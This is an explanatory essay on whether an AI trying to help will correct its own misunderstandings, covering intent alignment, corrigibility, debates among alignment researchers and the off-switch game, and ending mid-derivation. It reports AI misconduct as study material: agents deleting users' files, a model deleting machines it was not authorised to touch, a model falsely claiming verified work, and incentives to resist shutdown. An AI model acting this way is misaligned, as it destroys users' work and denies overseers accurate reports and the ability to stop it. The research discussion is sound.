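# Whether honest misunderstandings correct themselves in an AI that is trying to help

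## What intent alignment and honest misunderstanding mean

Intent alignment means that an AI system is trying to do what its principal wants. The principal is the person or group the system is meant to serve. The term comes from AI alignment, the field of research on getting AI systems to act as people intend, and it describes only a system's motives. An intent-aligned system can still be ignorant, clumsy or wrong about what its principal wants. An honest misunderstanding is an intent-aligned system's false belief about what its principal wants.

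Many people expect honest misunderstandings to correct themselves, because a system that sincerely wants to help has reason to welcome the news that it has misread someone. How far this is true depends largely on what "wants" and "correct" mean.

### Christiano's definition

In 2018, Paul Christiano, a researcher who worked on alignment at OpenAI, defined an AI, A, as aligned with its operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He first called this "alignment" and later settled on "intent alignment", since other researchers used the shorter word for a wider set of problems. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Christiano described the stereotypical failure as a system that wants the future to hold a lot of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. Such a system is misaligned even if it understands people very well.

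An aligned AI is like a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what H wants. Learning more about H would make the assistant better at the job, but the assistant was already aligned. In *AI Alignment Landscape*, a 2019 talk, Christiano treated alignment and competence as separate parts of the problem of making AI go well. On this division, misunderstanding H is a failure of competence. A summary posted under the talk expresses the hope that well-motivated systems will check with people before taking unusual irreversible actions, which would make flaws in their abilities matter less.

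"Trying to do what H wants" has two readings. Suppose A goes to buy apples for H because it thinks H likes them, when H really prefers oranges. A is trying to do what H wants in the *de dicto* sense, because it aims to do whatever H wants. It is not doing so in the *de re* sense, which would require trying to get the thing H in fact wants, oranges. Christiano intends the *de dicto* reading, so A counts as aligned even though it failed.

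Let *w* be what H wants and *ŵ* be what A believes H wants. A tries to bring about *ŵ*. The *de re* reading requires that *ŵ* = *w*. The *de dicto* reading requires only that A pursues *ŵ* because A believes it is what H wants, so that A's efforts would change if *ŵ* did. An honest misunderstanding occurs when A meets the *de dicto* condition but *ŵ* ≠ *w*. On the *de re* reading, a system would stop being aligned as soon as it misunderstood H, so the question of whether aligned systems correct their misunderstandings could not arise.

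The definition tolerates mistakes about what the principal wants, but it sets no limit on how far *ŵ* may lie from *w*. Suppose a system infers people's preferences from their behaviour, but starts with a bad theory of how people behave. It might arrive at a goal with no recognisable connection to its principal's wishes and pursue that goal sincerely. It would then behave just like a system with an alien goal. In principle, one could still tell the two apart by changing the system's belief about what its principal wants and seeing whether its behaviour changes too. But that test doesn't show how hard the belief is to change, and a sincere system could hold a belief about its principal that no ordinary evidence would change. Christiano concedes that the definition is very imprecise, and finds "what H wants" even more troublesome than "trying".

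### One request and the ways to get it wrong

Suppose a designer keeps several years of client work in one shared folder and tells an AI assistant to clear out the old project files. The designer wants the assistant to move the finished projects to an archive drive.

Christiano listed four ways an aligned assistant can go wrong, and all four could happen with this request. The assistant can misunderstand the instruction, taking "clear out" to mean "delete", and delete the finished projects. It can lack a fact about the world. It might move the projects as the designer wished, unaware that the studio's website loads its pictures from that folder, and break the website. It can foresee a side effect without knowing that the principal dislikes it. For example, it might know that the move overwrites the date on every file, but not that the designer relies on those dates to settle arguments over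 bills. Or it can build a second AI that turns out not to share its motives. It might train a program to keep the folder tidy, reward the program for every gigabyte it frees, and end up with one that deletes whatever is large.

Deleting the projects and overwriting the dates are both honest misunderstandings, because the assistant is wrong about what the designer wants. Breaking the website comes from an error about the world. The difference is whether the assistant would have had to learn something about the designer or about the website to act well. The tidying program is neither kind of case. The assistant may have made either kind of error in choosing the reward, but the program now pursues a goal of its own, and the assistant's sincerity is no reason to expect the program to take the designer's views into account.

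The difference can be hard for the designer to see. If the assistant archives a project from 2023 that a client reopened last week, it may have misjudged what the designer means by "old", or it may not have known that the client had reopened the project.

Both sorts of error are common in the records of coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 20,574 real sessions and identifies 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly pushed back against the agent. An AI model labeled the episodes, some with more than one label, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. The agent had misread what the developer wanted in 26.95% of the episodes, and had misread the code or the state of the system in 11.56%. In 44.10% of the misreadings of intent, the developer had left out something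 that mattered and the agent had filled the gap with a plausible guess. For example, one developer asked for "pagination", meaning pages to click through, and the agent built endless scrolling. These figures leave out misreadings that nobody noticed, because an episode was counted only if the developer objected.

*Failure as a Process* (2026) traces 1,184 failed agent runs back to the error that decided each one. The most common trigger, at 30.7%, was an unverified false assumption about the task or the environment. Because this category combines misunderstandings of the task with errors about the environment, it is better evidence of how often agents act on unchecked beliefs than of how often they misunderstand people.

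An assistant can execute a task clumsily without any false belief about its principal, as when it knows which files the designer wants deleted but types the wrong path. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, posted a case in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted most of a user's Mac. Its command listed three project folders and then, by accident, the symbol for the user's entire home directory. GPT-5.6, a family of models that OpenAI introduced in July 2026, made a similar mistake. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who explained that the model tried to set up a temporary folder by redefining the variable that holds the location of the home directory, and deleted the home directory instead. Sottiaux called this "an honest mistake", but it was not an honest misunderstanding, because the model had not misread anyone's wishes.

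The computer often reports slips of this kind, for example with an error message when a path is mistyped. But no error message appears when an agent successfully deletes files that the designer wanted to keep, so the designer has to point out the mistake unless the agent thinks to look elsewhere for signs of the designer's wishes. The figures from Tang and colleagues are consistent with this. Agents made 20.21% of the fixes for malformed commands without prompting, compared with 2.99% of fixes across all episodes with a visible resolution.

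An assistant may also understand the request and pursue something else. It knows that the designer wants an archive, but it deletes the projects anyway because deletion is quicker and its training rewarded finished tasks. The folder ends up as empty as it does after an honest misunderstanding, but this assistant would learn nothing from the designer's explanation that "clear out" meant "archive". OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on the models, describes a real case in which the model wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew that it had not.

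Logs of behaviour seldom show which of these happened. In the largest group in the coding-agent study, 38.33% of episodes, the agent broke a constraint that the developer had stated explicitly. Tang and colleagues attribute most of these episodes to a failure to follow an instruction that the agent had clearly received. The agent may have lost track of the instruction, or it may have considered it and decided not to follow it, and only the second would count against its motives.

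OpenAI classifies these failures differently. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a public statement of how the company wants its models to behave, includes an example much like the designer's request, in which a user asks the assistant to "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI classifies this as "misaligned goals", along with cases where the assistant pursues a wrong objective or obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page. It reserves "execution errors" for tasks that the assistant understood but carried out badly. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* finds the scheme reasonable but suggests dividing "misaligned goals" further, according to why the model is trying to do the wrong thing. That reason matters a great deal for predicting what the assistant will do once the user complains, and Christiano's distinction between motive and knowledge is more useful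 for making that prediction.

### What "self-correcting" could mean

An error is self-correcting if the system's ordinary interactions with its principal remove it, without retraining, before it does serious harm. These interactions include correction, meaning any signal from the principal that the system has misread them, from a spoken objection to pressing an off switch. An error can therefore still be self-correcting if the system fixes it only after a complaint, provided the complaint comes in time.

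In practice, most corrections follow a complaint. In the coding-agent sessions, a resolution was visible in only 9.33% of episodes, and in 91.49% of those the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back. Part of this follows from how Tang and colleagues chose their cases, since they would mostly not have counted mistakes that the agent caught before the developer objected.

The standard also doesn't distinguish between correcting the assistant's belief, correcting its later behaviour and repairing the damage, though one can happen without the others. Suppose the assistant deletes the finished projects on Monday. On Tuesday the designer notices and explains that "clear out" meant "archive". The assistant accepts this, and its belief about what the designer wants is now correct. In March the designer makes the same request again and the assistant moves the next batch to the archive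 drive, so its later behaviour is correct too. The files deleted on Monday are still gone. If the studio keeps backups, somebody can restore them in ten minutes. If it does not, the designer has lost them.

A sincere wish to help affects what the assistant believes, and therefore how it behaves, but nothing the assistant learns on Tuesday can change whether the backup existed on Monday.

An incident at OpenAI followed much the same course. A user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of the family, to delete three remote virtual machines (computers simulated in software on a distant server). The model could not find machines 1, 2 and 3 where it looked, so it substituted machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved changes on machine 6 might be lost, and it stopped when the user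 objected, but neither step brought the work back. OpenAI attributes behaviour of this sort to overeagerness mixed with a habit of treating whatever the user has not plainly forbidden as allowed. The case is therefore at best partly an honest misunderstanding, but recognising an entirely honest one at that stage would not have restored the work either.

Lasting damage was rare among the coding agents. Tang and colleagues judged that developers lost only effort and trust in 90.50% of episodes, that the damage was easy to reverse in 8.44%, and that it was hard to reverse in 11 of the 16,118 episodes. Their AI judge matched the human experts on severity only 64% of the time, so the exact shares deserve little weight. The count was also low partly because developers were watching and stepped in. Even rare damage can matter to the person affected. Before OpenAI explained the home-directory deletions,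 two developers had complained publicly of files they could not recover, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*.

The assistant can also behave correctly while still holding a mistaken belief. If the designer tells it never to delete anything, it might comply while still believing that the designer would be happier with the old projects gone. The assistant is then deferring, which means doing what its principal decides even though it disagrees. This may be enough to protect the archive, but the mistaken belief will mislead the assistant on the next request that the rule does not cover.

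The opposite happens when the assistant understands the explanation on Tuesday and begins the next session with no memory of it. Among the coding agents, the chance of pushback in a session was 0.519 if the previous session on the same project had included pushback, and 0.336 if it had not. Some projects and developers probably generate more friction than others, which would produce such a gap even if agents remembered everything. But the same types of error also tended to recur across sessions, and Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that such problems come back until someone fixes their cause.

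The designer can also repair the damage without correcting the assistant's misunderstanding. After finding the folder empty, the designer restores it from the backup, moves the projects to the archive by hand and doesn't mention the mistake to the assistant, which deletes the next batch in March.

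## The argument that a sincere helper corrects its own errors

The argument that honest misunderstandings correct themselves starts from the idea that some of a person's wishes are much easier to predict than others. Most are hard to predict, but it is easy to predict that people want to be understood and want an assistant to stop when asked. The assistant that deleted the designer's finished projects was wrong about what "clear out" meant, but it could still have predicted that the designer would want to hear about the deletion and would want it to stop on request.

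### What a system can know about someone it has misread

Christiano set out the idea in a 2017 essay, *Corrigibility*. A corrigible system tends to help people find and fix its errors, and does not resist when they change it or stop it. The agents in the essay are "act-based": they act on what their overseer wants in the short term, without relying on a theory of what would be best for the overseer in the long run. Some short-term wishes concern the agent itself. For example, the overseer wants a tidy folder and also wants the agent to stop when asked. An agent that acts on these wishes therefore needs no extra mechanism to obey an off button. In Christiano's words, it "turns off because that's what the overseer prefers", even if it has learned nothing about folders from the button press.

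Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all systems will protect their goals from modification, because a system with new goals would do less for its present ones. He regarded systems that have preferences about their own goals as an odd exception. Christiano expects them to be the usual case among powerful AI systems, because an overseer has preferences about whether a system guards its goals, and an act-based agent takes those preferences into account.

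The agent still has to know what those preferences are. Christiano thinks a rough model of people is enough. One design he considers chooses each action *a* by predicting how a person would answer the question "how happy would you be if I did *a*?" If the assistant has misread "clear out", it greatly overestimates how happy the designer would be if it deleted the finished projects. If the designer sees what is happening and says "stop", the assistant has to estimate how happy the designer would be if it kept deleting anyway. Even a very crude model of people gives a low estimate, whatever the assistant believes about old projects. So the assistant stops, although its first estimate is as wrong as before.

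Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, suggested that this judgment of what is easy to predict is anthropocentric. Christiano argued in reply that recognising that a plan would mislead someone is objectively easier than inventing one, so a system that can deceive people on purpose should be able to predict that they would object. He added that such predictions should improve as systems become more capable, and that people will have plenty of evidence about these predictions long before systems are very powerful.

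The reply is convincing about deliberate manipulation but much less so about accidents. Suppose the assistant deletes the projects and reports that it has cleared the folder. The report misleads the designer, who pictures a full archive drive. This took no skill at deception, and the comparison between the two tasks gives no assurance that the assistant could have noticed the problem. The assistant didn't know that the designer meant "archive", so it couldn't see that its report was misleading.

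Christiano also limits the claim mostly to situations like those in the system's training, and leaves open how reliable the predictions are elsewhere. Nor does the claim cover sincere systems that accept correction only as a means to their overseer's long-term good. Such an assistant might believe that the studio will do better without its old files, and treat the designer's "stop" as an obstacle to the designer's own success. Christiano warns that a slight difference in values could then make the system and its overseer adversaries. He sees the same danger in systems that infer a person's values slightly differently from how the person would work them out on reflection. He thinks such a difference is quite likely, because a system's model of a person will inevitably be misspecified, meaning that its hypotheses leave out the true one.

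### The argument in premises

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who discussed Christiano's 2018 definition with him at length, reached a similar conclusion through a different argument. He reasoned that a system trying to help someone should maintain a belief about what that person cares about and gather information to refine it, because a more accurate belief would let it help more effectively. Researchers have also built this incentive to learn into formal models of assistance.

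Both routes lead to the same starting point. The system is trying to do what its principal wants, and it knows that its principal wants to be understood better, so it is willing to take correction. Christiano goes further and describes a "basin of attraction", in which systems with many different imperfect beliefs all improve towards the same acceptable outcome. But even the more modest conclusion, that one honest misunderstanding will correct itself, requires more than willingness. It needs five further premises:

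1. The correction comes before the misunderstanding does harm that nobody can undo.
2. The principal notices the error and says so.
3. The system gives the correction enough weight to change what it does.
4. The system's hypotheses about the principal include the true one, so that the correction moves its beliefs the right way.
5. The improvement lasts into new situations.

Even a sincere assistant may not receive a correction in time, or understand it. The designer may object after the only copy of a file is gone, or may never open the folder and so never object. If the designer does say "that's not what I meant", an assistant that is 99% sure of its interpretation might decide that the remark refers only to the one file on the screen.

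A correction can also move a belief in the wrong direction, or not far enough. Suppose the assistant thinks "clear out" can only mean deleting everything or deleting everything older than two years. When the designer complains, the assistant sincerely switches to the second reading, but it is still deleting projects. An assistant that learns to archive old projects might still delete old invoices next month, because it learned a rule about project folders when the designer cared about records in general.

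The argument needs all five premises to hold for the same misunderstanding, so moderate doubts about each one add up. If, as an illustration, each premise held 90% of the time when the earlier ones held, all five would hold about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The true rates surely differ between a chatbot that drafts letters and an agent that manages servers.

The assistant can obey a plain order to stop without knowing why the designer objected, even if the correct interpretation isn't among its hypotheses. Christiano's off button works this way, which makes it one of the most secure parts of the argument. But it protects the designer only from actions that the designer knows about in time and forbids. If the assistant makes a hundred decisions about files each week, it has to learn from the few that the designer sees.

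### Motivation, competence and which is more urgent

If an AI that is trying to help will correct its own errors, researchers can concentrate on getting it to try. Shah drew roughly this conclusion from Christiano's definition. Researchers had often divided the problem of building safe AI into defining the behaviour they wanted and building a system that optimises for it. Shah read Christiano as proposing to divide it instead into motivation (getting a system to try to do what people want) and competence (making it good enough to succeed).

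Shah preferred this division partly because small errors seemed to do less damage under it. If a definition of good behaviour is slightly wrong, a powerful optimiser can exploit the error and produce terrible results, which Shah connected to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being useful once people aim at it. A well-motivated but somewhat incompetent system would probably cause small problems. Shah also pointed out that people already provide examples of good motivation, since they can try to help one another even though nobody knows how to work out the best possible behaviour for another person's goals. The new division also leaves room for the system and the person to talk to each other, which the older one handles awkwardly. Shah acknowledged that the division was imprecise and that researchers had done little work within it.

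Shah's more controversial claim was that the urgent part of the problem is motivation. Shah wrote that a system trying to do what people want could certainly make mistakes, but that it seemed much less likely to cause something like human extinction. Shah expected such a system to realise easily that it should help people understand their values and avoid drastic irreversible actions in the meantime. On this view, honest misunderstandings matter less because a well-motivated system will help to deal with them.

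Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety and philosophy, found the division useful but denied that it separates urgent problems from less urgent ones. He considered two problems of competence crucial: helping people understand their own values, and defending those values against manipulation by other AI systems. A well-motivated system could also damage people's values itself. It might give them power faster than their moral judgment could develop, or offer them new pleasures as hard to resist as the most addictive video games. It might sincerely produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

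Such harms are a particular problem for the argument about self-correction because they affect the person who is supposed to do the correcting. Suppose the assistant uses a bad argument to convince the designer that old work has no value, and the designer approves the deletion. The assistant was trying to help and asked first, but the only person who could have corrected its misunderstanding now shares it.

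Dai also doubted that a powerful system could safely ask people about whatever it was considering. Dai compared a person to a badly designed AI, full of security holes and unsure of its own goals. A much more capable system would have to break its proposals into smaller questions that a person could judge soundly, then infer from the answers what the person would say about the whole. A system that did this badly could corrupt the person's judgment or draw the wrong conclusion from the answers. If Dai is right, a system must already be quite competent before people can rely on correction to improve it.

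Shah replied that developers could gradually extend what AI systems do. People would answer questions cautiously and deliberate for a long time before approving anything with a large effect. Shah thought the remaining problems mostly required action by people and institutions. A well-motivated system would help its operators work out hard questions of value if they wanted to, but Shah saw little hope of building a system that would make unwilling operators do so.

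Dai objected that this reasoning would also make motivation less urgent. If people can coordinate well enough to handle threats to their values, they could coordinate to delay AI until researchers had solved the problem of motivation. Shah answered that it is easier to set norms for a new practice than to halt one already under way, but offered this only as a tentative explanation of an intuition. Shah also dropped an earlier argument that manipulation was a more distant problem, and said that the original claim about urgency had not been meant to cover the problems Dai raised. Shah was willing to support the division without any claim about urgency.

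Christiano and Dai put rough numbers on their disagreement. Christiano estimated a more than one in three chance that AI would be solidly superhuman within 20 years of subjective time. He thought alignment failures would destroy perhaps 20% of the future's value in those cases. Multiplying the two gives a loss of nearly 7%, or about 0.3% a year. He guessed that work on how society's values change would be about a tenth as cost-effective as work on alignment. Dai thought well-motivated systems that corrupt human values were about as great a risk as badly motivated systems, and put each risk above 20% if superhuman AI arrived within the same period.

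These were personal estimates, and neither could offer much evidence to persuade the other. They disagreed less about how to divide researchers. Dai counted about twenty people working full-time on motivation and none on the corruption of values, and thought the second problem deserved two even if its risk was ten times smaller. Christiano was happy with a ratio of about ten to one. He also agreed that nobody should use a definition to settle which research matters most.

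Seven years later, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) made a similar distinction and gave a further reason for ranking motivation first. It classes harm as misalignment if the AI knows that the developer did not intend what it is doing, and as a mistake if the AI does not realise it is causing harm. It considers severe harm from mistakes significantly less likely, because mistakes involve no adversary and ordinary safety engineering can therefore deal with them. An honest misunderstanding counts as a mistake on this definition, and the AI has no motive to hide it. But the definition covers only short sequences of outputs that directly cause harm, while Dai was worried about influence that builds up over many conversations, none of which looks harmful.

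A single misunderstanding can also involve both competence and incompetence. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes harms from misdirected competence, where a system is very good at something it should not be doing, from harms from incompetence. The assistant that deletes the archive is bad at understanding the designer and good at deleting files. Its error would be easier to correct if it understood the designer better, but more damaging if it were better at deleting files. Developers may not be able to improve one skill alone, and people who worry most about AI takeover may object to remedies for incompetence because they make systems more competent.

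Experiments suggest that many failures involve no steady mistaken belief at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into bias, its tendency to fail in the same way each time, and variance, its tendency to give different results when it repeats a task:

error = bias² + variance

They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". In the designer's case, an attempt scores 1 if the assistant archives the projects and 0 if it deletes them. An assistant that always misreads the request has an average score of 0. Its error is (1 − 0)² = 1, all of it from bias. An assistant that understands the request but slips in two attempts out of ten has an average score of 0.8. Its squared bias is 0.04 and its variance is 0.16, so variance makes up 80% of its error. Explaining the request can help the first assistant but not the second,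 which already understands it.

Hägele and colleagues tested several models from 2025 on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI risk, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but not on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

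This supports Dai's general point that incompetence can be urgent, although it has no direct bearing on the corruption of values. It is weaker evidence about how often systems misunderstand people, because the tasks used to measure bias had well-defined right answers and left little room for the kind of ambiguity in "clear out the old project files". The measure also doesn't separate sincere misunderstandings from bad motives, since either could make a system fail in the same way every time.

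Training a system to be helpful can contribute to accidents. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) examines how agents trained to be helpful respond to errors in their environment, such as obstacles that keep them from finishing a task. The agents can shift from reliable work to unguided exploration that includes harmful actions. An agent that gave up at the first error would do less damage but be less helpful.

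### When a mistaken belief becomes a different goal

The division between motivation and competence assumes that one can distinguish a system with a false belief about its principal from a system with a different goal. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, questioned this assumption using the example of inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring what people want from what they do.

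A common version assumes that a person in situation *s* chooses action *a* with probability

*P*(*a* | *s*, *R*) ∝ exp(*β* *Q*ᴿ(*s*, *a*))

Here *R* is a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and *Q*ᴿ(*s*, *a*) is the reward expected over time, according to *R*, from taking action *a* in state *s*. *β* measures how reliably the person chooses the best action. After watching the person, the system favours whichever *R* makes the observed actions most likely.

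Suppose the designer wants to be paid but hates writing invoices. Every morning the designer opens the billing program, closes it and spends an hour adjusting the studio's logo. A system that sets *β* high assumes that people nearly always do what serves them best, so it infers that the designer cares more about perfecting the logo than getting paid. It becomes more certain of this each morning the pattern repeats, and it tries to help by silencing the payment reminders and suggesting new fonts.

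Kosoy asked whether such a system is still intent-aligned because it is trying to do what the user wants, and at what point being wrong about a wish becomes pursuing something unrelated to it. Shah answered that the system Kosoy described would not be intent-aligned and, even more clearly, would not be corrigible, but admitted that the boundary was fuzzy. Shah's answer is hard to reconcile with Christiano's definition, because a system that pursues the logo believing that the designer wants it still meets the *de dicto* condition.

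It matters whether the system keeps learning what the designer wants after it reaches a conclusion. One version studies the designer for a month, settles on a reward function and hands it to a planner that never uses evidence about the designer's wishes again. The planner's goal is a better logo, and would stay the same even if the designer's wishes changed completely. Another version keeps learning, and treats the designer's complaint about missing payments as further evidence of what the designer wants. It may misinterpret the complaint, but its goal still depends on the designer. It is reasonable to say that the second version has a mistaken belief and the first has a different goal, because the first version's goal no longer responds to evidence about the designer.

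A system that would change its mind only after ten thousand complaints is still trying to serve the designer in some sense, but the correction will come too late to help. Calling this system sincere but very hard to correct is better than redefining "sincere" until it excludes every troublesome case.

Kosoy also argued that whether a program is "trying" to do something depends partly on how an observer interprets it. Shah agreed, but thought that the answer would usually be clear to someone who had all the information, and that an interpretation can still be evidence about whether a system is safe. People who test AI systems already have to make such interpretations. *ConflictBench* (2026), which tests how AI systems behave when human welfare conflicts with their own survival or tasks, includes instructions for judging an AI's motives from its written reasoning and its actions. An AI that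 tries to save a person but is too limited or confused to succeed counts as aligned, while a capable but self-interested one does not. However, another instruction marks an episode as a failure if the AI's last action directly causes the bad outcome, so the judgment also depends on results. The written reasoning may also leave out what drove the AI's choice.

Sometimes the principal's wishes also conflict with each other. The essay *intent alignment seems incoherent* argues that a person has many conflicting urges, and that an AI would have to resolve the conflicts before it could follow the person's "intent". The wish to be obeyed when one says "stop" is often clearer than the rest, which helps Christiano's argument, but it can conflict with other wishes too. Suppose the designer asks the assistant to lock the logo files until the invoices are done, and to ignore any pleading. An hour later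 the designer says "unlock them". If the assistant treats this as a correction, it breaks the earlier instruction, but if it refuses, it may be ignoring a genuine change of mind.

### Whether the claim is true by definition

People often say that someone who ignores a complaint wasn't really trying to help. Judging AI systems the same way makes the argument impossible to refute, because any system that doesn't accept correction is counted as insincere. The argument then can't help anyone predict which systems will accept correction.

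One sentence in *Corrigibility* can be read in a similar way. Christiano writes that if people are unhappy on average with how corrigible a benign act-based agent is, "then by construction it is mistaken about our short-term preferences." By "benign" he means that the agent acts in accordance with people's preferences. This definition makes any lack of corrigibility in such an agent a mistake about what people want, but it doesn't show that the mistake is rare. Only his separate claim, that the wish to correct an AI is easy to predict, could reassure a developer, and that claim could be false.

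If an assistant misunderstands what corrections mean, ordinary correction is a poor remedy. Suppose it believes that the designer hates interruptions and grumbles constantly without wanting anything to change. It takes "no, not those files" as more grumbling and carries on, out of consideration for the designer. The designer now has to correct that belief with more corrections. An unmistakable correction, such as pressing an off switch, may still work, but the ordinary complaints that should have taught the assistant what "clear out" meant will not.

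An exchange between Shah and Kosoy shows how much a definition can reasonably exclude. Kosoy imagined a well-meaning AI, Alpha, that takes a catastrophic, irreversible action because it is wrong about reality. A malicious superintelligence, Beta, has exploited Alpha's reasoning to make it think it may be living in a simulation that Beta runs. Shah replied that if Alpha could predict that its user would say no to the action, Alpha would not be corrigible, and it would be hard to call it intent-aligned. That seems right, because Alpha would be knowingly acting against its user's wishes. Kosoy answered that Alpha might be unable to predict the refusal, since the user in the supposed simulation would say yes.

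In Kosoy's version, Alpha's false belief about the world leads to a false belief about what its user would approve of. Shah doubted that such a case was likely, and it is certainly exotic. But calling this Alpha insincere as well would make sincerity depend on having correct beliefs, and Christiano's definition was meant to separate the two.

People can test the argument if they identify sincerity without looking at how a system responds to correction. They could use the earlier test for an alien goal, as long as they change the system's belief by some means other than correction, such as editing its memory directly. They could then let the system misread a new request and see what it does when the principal objects. If the assistant passes the first test but keeps deleting the designer's projects after a clear complaint, it is a counterexample to the claim that sincere systems accept correction.

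## The mathematics of letting a person object

Shah argued that a system trying to help someone should want a more accurate picture of what that person cares about. Decision theory makes this argument exact using the value of information, which is how much better we can expect a decision to turn out if the decider learns something first. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain conditions, this value is never negative. A later model, the off-switch game, applies the same reasoning to a machine that can choose whether to let a person stop it.

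### Good's theorem

Suppose the designer's assistant is 90% sure that "clear out" means "delete". Deleting the finished projects is worth 10 to the designer if the assistant is right, and −60 if the designer wanted an archive. Leaving the folder alone is worth 0. These numbers are utilities, which measure how good an outcome is for the designer. The expected utility of an action is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Deleting at once therefore has an expected utility of

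0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−60) = 3

This is better than 0, so if the assistant has to choose now, it should delete.

Suppose the assistant can ask first, and the designer will answer correctly. It will delete the files if the answer is yes and leave the folder alone if the answer is no, which gives 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Asking is worth 6 to the designer, even though the assistant expects to hear "yes, delete them". All the gain comes from the one case in ten where the answer changes what the assistant does.

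Good's theorem generalises this. Let *a* stand for any available action and *E* for any of the things the agent might learn, exactly one of which is true. Let *p*(*E*) be the probability of learning *E*, and EU(*a* | *E*) the expected utility of *a* once the agent has learned it. Then

Σ_*E* *p*(*E*) · max_*a* EU(*a* | *E*) ≥ max_*a* EU(*a*)

The left side is the expected utility of learning first and then choosing the best action, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing the best action now.

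The proof is short. Let *a*\* be the action that looks best now. Whatever the agent learns, it can still choose *a*\*, so for every *E*,

max_*a* EU(*a* | *E*) ≥ EU(*a*\* | *E*)

Multiplying both sides by *p*(*E*) and summing over every *E* turns the left side into the value of learning first. The right side becomes EU(*a*\*), because the current expected utility of *a*\* is the average of what it would be after each possible discovery. Schwarz puts this step more compactly in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, writing that an average of maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the average. The two sides are equal only if some action would be best whatever the agent learned.

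Under the theorem, true evidence can still mislead an agent into a worse choice, but an agent that meets the conditions can't expect this before seeing the evidence.

Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a probability based on more evidence should be a better guide than one based on less. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces similar arguments to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

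The evidence also has to be free, meaning that learning it may change the agent's beliefs but not the available actions or their utilities. Schwarz gives the example of a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. A plot summary would inform the choice but also spoil the novel. An assistant planning a surprise party for the designer has the same problem, since asking whether the designer would like one ruins the surprise.

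### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to keep people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether this incentive changes if the machine tries to maximize a person's utility but is unsure what that person wants.

The game has two players, a robot and a human, and lasts one round. The robot is considering an action that would give the human a utility of *U*. The human knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or defer by proposing the action and letting the human either allow it or press the off switch.

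| Robot's choice | Utility if the human would allow the action | Utility if the human would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
| Defer | *U* | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The main theorem assumes that the human decides rationally, allowing the action if *U* is at least 0 and pressing the switch if *U* is negative. Deferring is then never worse in expectation than acting at once or switching off, and it is strictly better than both if the robot thinks the action could either help or do harm.

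The reason is visible in the table. With a rational human, deferring delivers the benefit of every good action and replaces every harmful one with 0. Compared with acting at once, it gains

*P*(*U* < 0) × E[−*U* | *U* < 0]

which is the probability that the action is harmful multiplied by the average size of the harm. For the assistant that was 90% sure, this is 0.1 × 60 = 6, the same figure as before. Compared with switching off, deferring gains the probability that the action is good multiplied by its average benefit. The robot's incentive to defer is the smaller of these two gains, because it measures deferring against the better alternative.

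The robot's incentive to defer depends on the human's decision carrying information about *U*. If the human pressed the switch at random, the robot could never do better by deferring than by choosing the better of acting and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore treat a press of the switch as evidence that the robot has misjudged the action.

The rationality condition is demanding because the human must know what the action is worth and choose accordingly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where a big red off switch within the child's reach would be irresponsible. If the robot is certain of *U*, deferring is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the analysis to any beliefs the robot might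 have and any pattern of human error. Whether the robot should defer still depends on how far it trusts its own judgment and the human's. A person may also send misleading signals, which give a confident robot a reason to overrule them. The result can change again when the robot and the human each know something the other doesn't.

### How confidence shrinks the incentive

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, illustrated the game with a hotel booking. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, by the philosopher Sven Neth (2025), works through the example and adds a second set of numbers. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking Alice into an expensive hotel. Rob doesn't know how much she would like it, and considers the booking's utility to her equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60.

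Booking at once has an expected utility of 10, the midpoint of the range. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. If she refuses, she gets 0. Asking first is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, so Rob should ask.

In Neth's second version, Rob is more confident, and the range runs from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40. Alice now has a 90% chance of approving, with an average utility of 45 if she does, so deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob still gains by asking, but the gain has fallen from 8 to 0.5.

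It falls this fast because confidence affects the incentive twice. If the range runs from −*m* to *n*, the probability of harm is *m*/(*m* + *n*) and the average harm is *m*/2. Multiplying them gives

gain from asking = *m*² / 2(*m* + *n*)

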